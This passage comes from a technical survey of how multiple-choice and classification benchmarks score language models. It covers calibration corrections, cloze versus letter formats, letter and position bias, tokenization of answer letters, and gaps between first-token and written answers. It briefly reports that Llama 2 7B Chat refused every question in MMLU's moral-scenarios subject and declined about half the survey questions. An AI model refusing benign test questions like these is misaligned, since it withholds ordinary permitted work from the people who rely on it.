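With labelled examples, the tester can avoid the assumption about the batch by averaging within each class first. In the made-up example, the average probability of "positive" is 0.92 for the positive reviews and 0.20 for the negative ones. The mean is 0.56, and with that as the threshold, all 100 predictions stay correct. Reif and Schwartz apply this idea to the demonstrations, whose labels the tester already has. They remove one demonstration at a time from the prompt, have the model classify it, and average the results by class. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this method beat contextual and domain-context calibration by a wide margin across 279 tasks. It also did so with instruction-tuned models, for which contextual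 calibration often lowered performance. Even with this method, the models remained much more accurate on some classes than on others.

Response bias correction, or RBCorr (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), instead uses a separate set of about 100 labelled examples, with equally many from each class. It computes each label's mean log-probability on these examples and subtracts it from that label's score on the remaining questions. Bhatt and Ivanova compared it with the older methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with two demonstrations in the prompt. On bAbI, a set of simple reading questions with the answers "Yes" and "No", the base model scored 59.0% without correction. Contextual calibration added 11.8 points, batch calibration 26.5 and RBCorr 28.9.

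The advantage over batch calibration was usually small, perhaps because the test sets were also balanced. On MMLU, where the labels were the letters A to D, both methods changed accuracy by less than a point, while contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 10 to 14 points.

A tester with labelled data can also choose how strongly to correct. Zhou and colleagues multiply the batch correction by a factor that they tune on labelled examples, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full amount. This raised PaLM 2-S's score on MRPC from 68.6% to 74.3%, but its average over the 13 tasks rose only from 74.3% to 75.3%.

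### Labels with several tokens

Most work on calibration uses single-token labels or scores only the first token. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, tested eight datasets with longer labels, such as "Business & Finance" and "card delivery estimate". When they first extended contextual calibration to the probability of the whole label, scores collapsed on most of the datasets. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes of equal size, Llama 3.1 8B had a macro-F1 of 1.0 out of 100, the score a model gets by putting every text into the same class.

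This happens because the ratio multiplies over the tokens. Suppose a real text makes each token of a wrong six-token label 1.5 times as probable as "N/A" does, just because labels are more likely to follow real texts. The label's ratio is then $1.5^6$, or about 11. A correct one-token label that became three times as probable has a ratio of only 3, so the wrong label is chosen. In an extreme example, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense added the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as a sixth sentiment label. The passage had a raw probability of about $10^{-14}$ after an enthusiastic product review, but contextual calibration gave it 99%.

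Their normalized contextual calibration takes the geometric mean of a label's $n$ token probabilities before dividing:

$$r_{\text{norm}}(c) = \left( \frac{P(v(c) \mid x)}{P(v(c) \mid x_{\varnothing})} \right)^{1/n}$$

With a single empty input, this is the same as ranking by the PMI score per token. In the invented example, the long label now scores 1.5 and the short one 3, so the correct label is chosen. On the product review, the method gave the passage from Dickens 4% and the correct label, "very positive", 81%.

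The results below are macro-F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B with five demonstrations:

| Dataset | Classes | Raw score | Per-token average | Contextual calibration | Normalized version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 42.3 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 38.2 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 1.0 | 92.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 5.3 | 67.7 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 0.1 | 59.5 |
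| Average of all eight | | 54.2 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |

Across five models, the normalized version averaged 6.9 to 8.8 points higher than the next best method. It helped less on multiple-choice questions in the cloze format. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.4 with the normalized version and 57.3 with the per-token average.

On AG News and SST-5, the normalized version did worse than the raw score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest the correction is unnecessary on these datasets because five demonstrations already show the model every label. But when they combined length normalization with batch calibration, Llama 3.1 8B scored well above the raw score on SST-5, at 49.5, and matched it on AG News, at 83.8. The model could therefore still gain from a correction on SST-5, and the empty inputs were probably a poor way to estimate the prior.

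### The model, or the model plus a tool

A corrected score doesn't measure what a user would see, because someone who types the prompt into an ordinary interface gets the uncorrected prediction. With batch calibration, the prediction for one review also depends on which other reviews are in the batch. Guo and Yuan treat batch calibration as a way to find a bias, not as a fix for a deployed system. A strong label prior can also be useful knowledge, since a model that rarely predicts "fraud" may be right if fraud is rare.

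Bhatt and Ivanova argue that correction makes comparisons fairer, because a preference for "No" can hide a model's ability to reason. This argument is strong for tests with two labels. In a test on good and bad reviews, the model's ability to tell them apart can be measured as the share of good-bad pairs in which the good review gets the higher score for "positive". Corrections with a fixed threshold move all the scores by the same amount, so they cannot change this share. They only change the score at which a review is labeled "positive", and the ability was already present in the uncorrected scores. A tester who cares only about that ability could report the share of correctly ordered pairs and skip calibration.

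Some correction methods also add information about the test. Contextual calibration doesn't, because it uses only the model's output on an empty input. Batch calibration relies on the labels being roughly balanced, which is information the model didn't have. RBCorr uses labelled examples, so its results aren't zero-shot in Aarab's sense.

The correction also has to be measured again for each model, prompt and dataset. When Bhatt and Ivanova transferred RBCorr's values to a related model or a different prompt, only about 10% of transfers kept at least 80% of the benefit. Transfers to another dataset of the same type succeeded 22% of the time. A comparison of models should give each model's accuracy before and after the correction.

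Accuracy with and without correction can lead to very different conclusions. On bAbI, most of the gap between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B came from the base model's preference for one of the two labels. The base model scored 59.0% and the tuned model 86.6%, but with RBCorr they scored 87.9% and 88.7%. The uncorrected scores alone would suggest that tuning greatly improved the model's reading.

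## Scoring the answer's text or its letter

Correcting the scores doesn't help if the prompt requires an answer in a form the model can't handle. The fourth premise was that the answer format doesn't obscure the model's ability. On a multiple-choice test, the tester can score the text of each option or only its letter, and some models do well with one method but no better than guessing with the other.

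### Three formats for one question

Take the question about the Earth's outer core again, now with four options:

```
Question: What does the Earth's outer core consist of?
A. rock
B. liquid iron alloy
C. water
D. none of the above
Answer:
```

In the letter format, the model reads this prompt and the tester scores " A", " B", " C" and " D". The hybrid format uses the same prompt, but the tester scores the option texts, such as " liquid iron alloy". In the cloze format, the prompt leaves out the four option lines, and the tester scores each text straight after "Answer:". Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *When Benchmarks are Targets* and call the letter format "symbol scoring".

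The cloze format is the easiest for a base model, which only has to predict text as it did in training. But *OLMES* (2024) points out that the format can't properly handle "none of the above". The phrase refers to a list of answers that isn't in the prompt, so its probability is the same whether or not the list contains the right answer. "Both A and B" has the same problem.

The letter format requires two steps. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a model asked what colour corn is has to choose "yellow" and then find the letter next to it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the second step symbol binding. The model has to work out the pairing from the prompt, because "B" stands for a different answer in each question and the pairing can't be stored in the model's weights. *When Models Decide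 and When They Bind* (2026) studies this process inside the model.

The hybrid format doesn't need symbol binding, and the model can still compare the options. But the candidates again differ in length, so the tester has to choose a normalization rule.

Robinson and colleagues argue for the letter format. If the question is which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*, the real one may score below another in the cloze format because Shakespeare's English is improbable text, whereas the letters have no grammar or length to distort the score. The letter format also takes less computation, since a question with four options needs one run of the model, compared with four in the cloze format and eight with the PMI score.

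### Whether the model can use the letters

These advantages only matter if the model can match each letter to its option. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans", in that order, and it chose "A". When they reversed the order, it still chose "A", which was now the label for French beans.

To measure this, they put each question to a model in every possible order, 24 of them for four options, and recorded how often it chose its most frequent answer. A model with perfect symbol binding scores 100%, even if its answer is wrong. A model that always says "A" scores 25%, since each option is in first place in a quarter of the orders. (Robinson and colleagues call 25% the random baseline, but random answers would actually score about 35%, because one option usually comes up more than six times in 24 by luck.)

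On 100 science questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Two large models that OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further, Codex on code and InstructGPT on instructions, did about twice as well as GPT-3 itself. Robinson and colleagues then compared accuracy in both formats, with five demonstrations. The cloze columns show the best of the raw score, the per-token average and PMI:

| Dataset | GPT-3, cloze | GPT-3, letter | Codex, cloze | Codex, letter |
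|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze | 76.4 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

Codex scores twice as high as GPT-3 on elementary science when answers are scored by letter, but only 8 points higher in the cloze format. Codex is GPT-3 with extra training on Python files, which probably didn't teach it much science, so most of its lead by letter must come from using the letters better. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code teaches symbol binding because programs are full of lists and dictionaries. Training on code isn't enough, though, since a version of GPT-2 trained on code was still close to 25%.

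### Which tasks suit which format

The better format also depends on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. They scored the cloze format by the per-token average. These are the mean accuracies without demonstrations, in percent:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Letter |
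|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 62.6 | 89.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5 | 77.8 |
| MMLU | 40.1 | 63.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.9 | 73.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.7 | 69.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.8 | 34.4 |
| PIQA | 78.0 | 60.3 |
| WinoGrande | 65.6 | 58.1 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the type of task. The first five benchmarks consist of exam-style questions, many of which are phrased as "Which of the following…" and make little sense without the list of options. In the last three, the model has to continue a text (in WinoGrande, with the name that fits a gap). Language models are trained to predict continuations, so the cloze format suits these tasks.

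This is plausible, but some of the differences come from the prompts. In the cloze format, Lee and colleagues gave the models only the question, without the "Answer:" that the letter prompt had. A question alone gives a base model little indication that a short answer comes next. A single demonstration raised Llama 3.1 8B's cloze accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 45.9% to 65.9%, probably because it showed that an answer follows the question. The per-token average is also a weak choice for CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, where PMI did better in Holtzman and colleagues' tests.

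The letter prompt for HellaSwag had the opposite problem. It listed the four endings and then closed with "Completion:", which is a cue to continue the story rather than name a letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.2%, the same as guessing. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) reports 52.8% for the same model on HellaSwag, also scored by letter and without demonstrations, using a prompt that announced multiple-choice questions and ended with "Answer:". That is still far below the model's 78.5% in the cloze format, so the task type matters, but the wording seems to account for a large part of the gap in the table.

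Demonstrations mostly help the weaker format, since they show the model what kind of answer is expected. Using up to ten usually didn't close the gap between the formats. But on HellaSwag, the base version of Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) went from 25.2% by letter to 74.6% with one demonstration and 81.4% with two, nearly matching its cloze accuracy of 81.7%. The instruction-tuned version scored 86.3% by letter without any demonstrations, compared with 80.7% in the cloze format. Continuation tasks therefore don't always favour the cloze format, and they seem to favour it less as models get stronger.

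### Choosing the format question by question

If some questions suit one format and some the other, a tester could choose the format for each question separately. In the first of two attempts at this, Lee and colleagues wrote grammatical rules, such as using the cloze format when the option continues the question as one sentence. They then trained a small classifier, DeBERTaV3, on questions labelled by these rules. Averaged over the 22 models, accuracy was 7.9 points lower on MMLU and 17.0 points lower on OpenBookQA than with the better format for the whole benchmark. This counts against the explanation by task type, at least if "type" means how a question is phrased.

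They trained their second classifier on the models' results, labeling each training question with the format that gave the right answer. If both formats did, they chose the one with the clearly larger lead over the runner-up, and if neither did, they dropped the question. This classifier raised accuracy over the better single format by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. On the other benchmarks, the average change was at most about a point. Lee and colleagues conclude that testing with one fixed format often underestimates what models can do.

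Choosing the better format inflates the score by an amount that depends on how the tester chooses. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an earlier family of Olmo models, follows the OLMES standard by running each benchmark in both formats and keeping the better result for each model. With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 75% in both formats, the better of two independent results is on average 0.8 points too high. That error is small compared with giving a model a score of 25% because it can't use letters.

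Choosing the format separately for each question is riskier. If the tester counted a question as correct whenever either format got it right, random guessing on four options would score 44% instead of 25%. Lee and colleagues avoid this because their classifier chooses the format before the model answers. But they describe the classifier's input as the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If that means the correct answer, a higher score could come from the classifier rather than the model.

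Suppose a model answers "A" to every HellaSwag question. Its letter accuracy is then about 25%. A classifier that has the correct answer can learn to choose the letter format when the answer is "A" and the cloze format otherwise. With a letter accuracy of $L$ and a cloze accuracy of $C$, the combined accuracy is:

$$L + (1 - L) \cdot C$$

The reported results are very close to this formula:

| Model and benchmark | Letter | Cloze | Formula | Reported |
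|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, HellaSwag | 25.1 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 78.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PIQA | 49.1 | 76.7 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIQA | 51.6 | 81.2 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

In all four cases, the letter answers are no better than guessing, so they shouldn't add anything to the cloze answers. The classifier can only identify correct guesses if it has the correct answer or can work it out itself, and in both cases the gain comes from the classifier, not the language model. The first classifier had the same input and gained nothing, as expected, because its training labels didn't depend on which option was correct. The second gained less than 0.1 points on SocialIQA, the one benchmark that Lee and colleagues kept out of the training data. The formula fits WinoGrande less well, predicting higher scores than those reported.

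The averages for the two formats don't involve the classifier, so this problem doesn't affect them. But the gains from choosing a format for each question are weak evidence of hidden ability until someone repeats the experiment without the answer in the classifier's input.

### Preferred letters and preferred positions

A model that can answer by letter may still be biased toward some letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same position. LLaMA 30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy ranged from 60.9% when the answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C. The favoured letter differed even between models of the same family trained on the same data.

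The model might prefer the letter "A" or whichever option comes first. These preferences look the same in an ordinary prompt, where "A" always comes first. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) separates them by reversing only the letters, then only the order of the lines with their letters attached, and then only the answer texts.

Take just two options, " rock" and " liquid iron alloy". Let $c$ be the lead of the alloy based on its content, $\alpha$ the advantage of the letter "A" over "B", and $\beta$ the advantage of first place over second. If these simply add up, the four prompts give the following leads. The last column uses invented values of $c = 0.8$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$:

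| Prompt | First line | Second line | Lead of the alloy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. rock | B. liquid iron alloy | $c - \alpha - \beta$ | −0.2 |
| Letters swapped | B. rock | A. liquid iron alloy | $c + \alpha - \beta$ | 1.4 |
| Lines swapped | B. liquid iron alloy | A. rock | $c - \alpha + \beta$ | 0.2 |
| Texts swapped | A. liquid iron alloy | B. rock | $c + \alpha + \beta$ | 1.8 |

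The model gets the original question wrong although it favours the right content. Swapping the letters changes the lead by $2\alpha$, or 1.6, and swapping the lines changes it by $2\beta$, or 0.4, so in this example the letter affects the lead more than the position does.

Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind on 20 models. They measured bias as the standard deviation of four accuracies, one each for the questions whose correct answer is A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the bias was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that "B" could appear on any line, reduced it only to 5.1, but removing the letters and asking for the option's text reduced it to 1.0. They conclude that the main cause is a preference for certain letters, and that position has a smaller, less regular effect.

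Later evidence is mixed. Removing the letters also changes what the model has to produce, so the lower bias may not be due to the letters alone. For Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing them slightly increased the bias on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffling experiment with 11 models, and the effects varied so much that they call the results inconclusive.

On legal questions, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) finds that an option's position matters more than its letter. The study gave models the answer options without the question and put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. A model that chooses only by position averages exactly 25%, however strong its preference. Amazon's Nova Pro had a clear position preference and averaged 27.1%, which isn't reliably above chance. Whether position or letter matters more probably depends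 on the model and the test.

A preference has the most influence when the model's confidence is low. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), attribute order effects to uncertainty between the top options combined with a preference for certain positions. Consistent with this, when Zheng and colleagues corrected for the preference, the predictions that changed were mostly low-confidence ones, and the new answer was usually the former runner-up.

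A tester can remove the bias without knowing which kind it is. In the two-option example, averaging the results from the original prompt and the one with swapped texts gives exactly $c$. With four options, the tester can rotate the texts through the four places and average each text's probability over the four prompts. This takes four runs, so the letter format no longer uses less compute than the cloze format.

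Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, needs fewer runs. It rotates the options for only a small share of the questions and averages the log-probability of each letter $d$ over the $n$ rotations $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d) \propto \exp\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(d \mid x^{(k)}) \right)$$

Rotating a question's options puts every text next to every letter once, so the content contributes equally to each letter's average, and the remaining differences show the model's preference for certain letters. The tester averages this preference, called the prior, over the rotated questions and divides the letter probabilities of all other questions by it. If the tester rotates 5% of the questions, the test takes an average of 1.15 runs per question. Unlike batch calibration, PriDe doesn't assume that each letter is correct equally often. It reduced the bias and usually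 raised accuracy a little.

Some tests present the answer options in only two orders. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) lists them in their published order and in reverse. This balances A against D and B against C, but it doesn't correct for a general preference for the outer positions, because the middle options stay in the middle. Options such as "all of the above" make any reordering difficult, so Alzahrani and colleagues edited three MMLU subjects by hand.

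Another remedy is to keep the list of options in the prompt but score the answers' texts instead of their letters. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend this hybrid format because it reduced bias compared with the letter format, although its accuracy was usually lower. It is a risky default for base models, since Wiegreffe and colleagues found that OPT 30B did much worse with it than with the cloze format. Replacing the letters with sets of symbols such as "$", "&", "#" and "@" lowered accuracy for all 11 models and made most of them more biased. Yi-6B dropped from third place on MMLU to seventh or eighth with rare symbols or cloze scoring.

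Newer models still have these preferences when they answer at once. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment of moving the correct answer on MMLU, grading the letter each model wrote. The table shows the gap between the best and worst position, in points:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five demonstrations | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
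| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

They conclude that larger models are less biased. The trend is weak for direct answers without demonstrations, since Qwen3 235B has a larger gap than the 8B model. Reasoning reduces bias more consistently. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that it made little difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but DeepSeek's newer models show almost no bias in thinking mode. Label-likelihood scoring usually leaves out the reasoning, so it misses this reduction in bias.

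### The space before the letter

A tester who scores letters still has to choose which tokens to score. The candidates are " A", " B" and so on if the prompt ends with "Answer:", or "A", "B" and so on if it ends with "Answer: ", including the space. As with " Positive" and "Positive", the versions with and without the space are different tokens (in Llama 3.1, " D" is token 423 and "D" is token 35). Published studies use both conventions.

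One argument for scoring the bare letter is that the same token appears in the list of options, so the model could match the two directly. An argument for including the space is that the tokenizer would normally split "Answer: D" that way, so the training data would have contained the letter in that form.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two on 15 models with up to 72 billion parameters. On MMLU without demonstrations, every model scored higher with the space attached to the letter, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and 13 of the differences were statistically significant. This was enough to change the top model:

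| Model | "A" | " A" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 |

The differences were larger on some other datasets. Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 63.3% to 75.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Gemma 3 4B rose from 37.3% to 46.9% on HellaSwag. (The paper's text lists Qwen's 11.7-point gain under HellaSwag, but its full results list it under TruthfulQA.) With five demonstrations that used the matching token, Llama 3.1 8B still gained 1.9 points on MMLU. When the model reasoned before answering, the gain shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant. Numbered options avoid the issue for Llama 3.1 because its tokenizer always separates the space from the digit.

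Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that this choice matters more than the order of the options. Their finding applies to options shuffled at random, which leaves the correct answers spread over all four letters, so a model's preference for one letter helps on some questions and hurts on others. Moving every correct answer to one letter, as Zheng and colleagues did, has a much larger effect than the space.

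The space also affects confidence calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Here the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter after the tester has rescaled the letters to add up to 1. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the mean of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

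$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model's average confidence in a bin is 70% but only 60% of those answers are right, that bin has a gap of 10 points. Attaching the space to the letter lowered the error on MMLU for 12 of the 15 models, including from 7.4 to 1.7 points for Gemma 3 4B and from 2.6 to 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the error rose from 3.9 to 4.9, even though accuracy improved slightly.

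Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend attaching the space to the letter, as the LM Evaluation Harness usually does. The evidence supports this default for models whose tokenizers work this way. Anyone comparing a new result with a published one still has to check which token the older test scored, since a lead of one or two points on MMLU could come from the space alone.

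## Whether the top-scoring candidate is the answer the model would write

Even when a tester scores the right tokens, the scores only show which letter is most likely among the candidates. The model may be more likely to start its response with "The" or "Sure" than with any of those letters. Treating the top letter as the model's answer therefore depends on the fifth premise, that the top candidate is what the model would answer.

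### Four things a test can count

Suppose a chat model sees the question about the Earth's outer core with its four options. The letters share 4% of the probability for the first token of the reply: 0.6% for "A" (rock), 2.2% for "B" (liquid iron alloy), 0.7% for "C" and 0.5% for "D". The word "The" has 90%, and other tokens have the remaining 6%. Four reasonable tests can then disagree:

| What the test counts | Result | Point |
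|---|---|---|
| Most probable listed label | "B", with 55% of the letters' probability | yes |
| Most probable token in the whole vocabulary | "The" | no |
| Most probable full answer text | "A. rock" | no |
| Answer the model writes | depends on how the reply goes on | yes or no |

To score the full answer text, the tester multiplies each letter's probability by the probability of the words after it. If the model gives "rock" a probability of 80% after "A." and "liquid iron alloy" 20% after "B.", the products are 0.48% and 0.44%, so "A. rock" scores slightly higher.

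The written answer depends on every possible first token $t$:

$$P(\text{final answer is B} \mid x) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid x) \, P(\text{final answer is B} \mid x, t)$$

Choosing among the letters uses only four terms of this sum, which here carry 4% of the weight. If 70% of the replies that start with "The" give A as the answer, the model will answer A in at least 63% of its written replies, even though "B" scores highest among the letters.

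Even when the most likely first token is an option letter, it may not be the model's answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

### The 2023 dispute over MMLU scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the testing code. Meta had adapted the original code by MMLU's creators at Berkeley, while the leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness. Hugging Face also tried a third version of the code, from Stanford's HELM benchmark.

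All three prompts listed the options with letters, ended with "Answer:", and put five demonstrations before the question. The original prompt began with a line that introduced the multiple-choice questions and named their subject. HELM kept that line and added "Question:" before the question. The Harness left the line out and added "Question:" before the question and "Choices:" before the options.

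The larger difference was in what they compared. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM took the model's most probable output from the whole vocabulary, which had to be the correct letter. In Hugging Face's illustration, a model ranks the correct letter above the other three but gives the word "Zygote" a higher probability still, so it gets a point from the original code and none from HELM. The Harness compared full answers, each made up of a letter and the option's text. These are the accuracies, in percent:

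| Model | Original (best letter) | HELM (written letter) | Harness (letter and text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B came first with the Harness and third with the other two. Falcon 7B came last with the original code and fifth with the Harness.

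Scores from the original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points, so it made little difference here whether the model had to choose among the letters or could produce any token. The five demonstrations all ended in a letter, which presumably made a letter the most probable token in most cases. Scoring the options' text had a much larger effect, lowering the scores of the strong models and raising those of the three models whose letter-based scores were near chance. This would be expected if those three couldn't match letters to options.

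The developers of the Harness rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the whole leaderboard. Hugging Face was still concerned that limiting the choice to four letters might help weaker models too much.

HELM has since moved further toward written answers. Its older suite, HELM Classic, also had a method based on token probabilities. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, explain that they dropped this method because many companies' interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, don't provide the probabilities. Every model now has to write the letter of its answer. Claude 3 replied in complete sentences despite the five demonstrations, so they added an instruction to answer with a single letter. Their scores differ from the developers' published ones by up to 5 points, as with Claude 2.1, which got 73.5% when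 Anthropic had reported 78.5%.

### How often the first token and the written answer disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matched the choice in the model's full written reply. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order each time. To identify the choices in the written replies, they used a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model, which agreed with human labels 99% of the time.

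On the survey questions, the top-scoring answer differed from the written one in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B Chat, and in 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B Chat declined to answer about half of the questions, but one letter still had the highest probability each time. Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the disagreement for most models but did not eliminate it.

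Disagreement was less common on MMLU:

| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

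For Llama 2 7B Chat, the written answer differed from the top-scoring candidate on half the questions, but accuracy differed by only 6 points. On many of these questions both answers were wrong, and on the others gains and losses partly offset each other. The written score isn't always the better measure of knowledge. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written score there reflects its safety training more than what it knows.

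*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested how stable the two kinds of answer are. It reordered the options and measured the entropy of a model's answers, which is 0 if the answer never changes. For Google's Gemma 7B, the entropy was 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for written answers. For Mistral 7B, whose two answers rarely differed, it was 0.52 for both. With Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the written answers had less letter bias than even the first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

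Raimondi and colleagues argue instead that the order of the options disproportionately influences written answers and that likelihood ranking reduces this problem. The follow-up's results are evidence against this claim for instruction-tuned models that see the options and answer by letter.

Some of the disagreement between first-token scores and written answers arises because the answer letter isn't always the first token. Gemma 7B usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the letter was the third token. Its accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% when measured by the first token and 50.8% when measured by the written answer. Scoring the third token instead made its answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than its written answers.

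Newer models can fail in the same way. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3 14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. Written answers scored 77.2% without demonstrations, and letter scoring with a plain prompt and five demonstrations gave 75.8%. But accuracy fell to 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, when Verma used the chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the reply) and scored the letters at the start of the reply. The gap between this set-up and written answers was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B, so no standard correction would work for all models.

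Such large gaps are the exception. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited cybersecurity tests with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. The choice between scoring probabilities and scoring written answers affected eight of them, by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9. On survey questions, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that first-token probabilities closely matched the distribution of answers from repeated generation.

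The opening word of a reply often has little to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. The model solved about as many problems when forced to start with one of its less likely tokens.

### Supplying the start of the reply

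One remedy is to write the opening of the model's reply for it, so that a letter is the natural next token. Cappelletti and colleagues did this for eight instruction-tuned models with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

| Test | Opening supplied | Best letter is correct | Top token is a letter | Top token is the correct letter |
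|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | no | 63.1 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| MMLU | yes | 68.4 | 99.3 | 64.0 |
| SciQ (science questions) | no | 97.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| SciQ (science questions) | yes | 98.3 | 100.0 | 96.9 |

(If the top token is a letter 99.3% of the time, the two accuracies should differ by at most 0.7 points, not 4.4, so the two measurements must have differed in some other way.)

Without the supplied opening, Llama almost never started its reply to a SciQ question with a letter, yet its highest-scoring letter was correct 97.1% of the time. Ranking the letters can therefore give the right answer even when all of them are very unlikely. This doesn't always work, since Gemma 2 9B scored 31.8% on SciQ without the opening and 98.3% with it. On the three tests that Cappelletti and colleagues highlight, scoring letters with the opening was often as accurate as letting the models answer freely and having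 another model read the replies.

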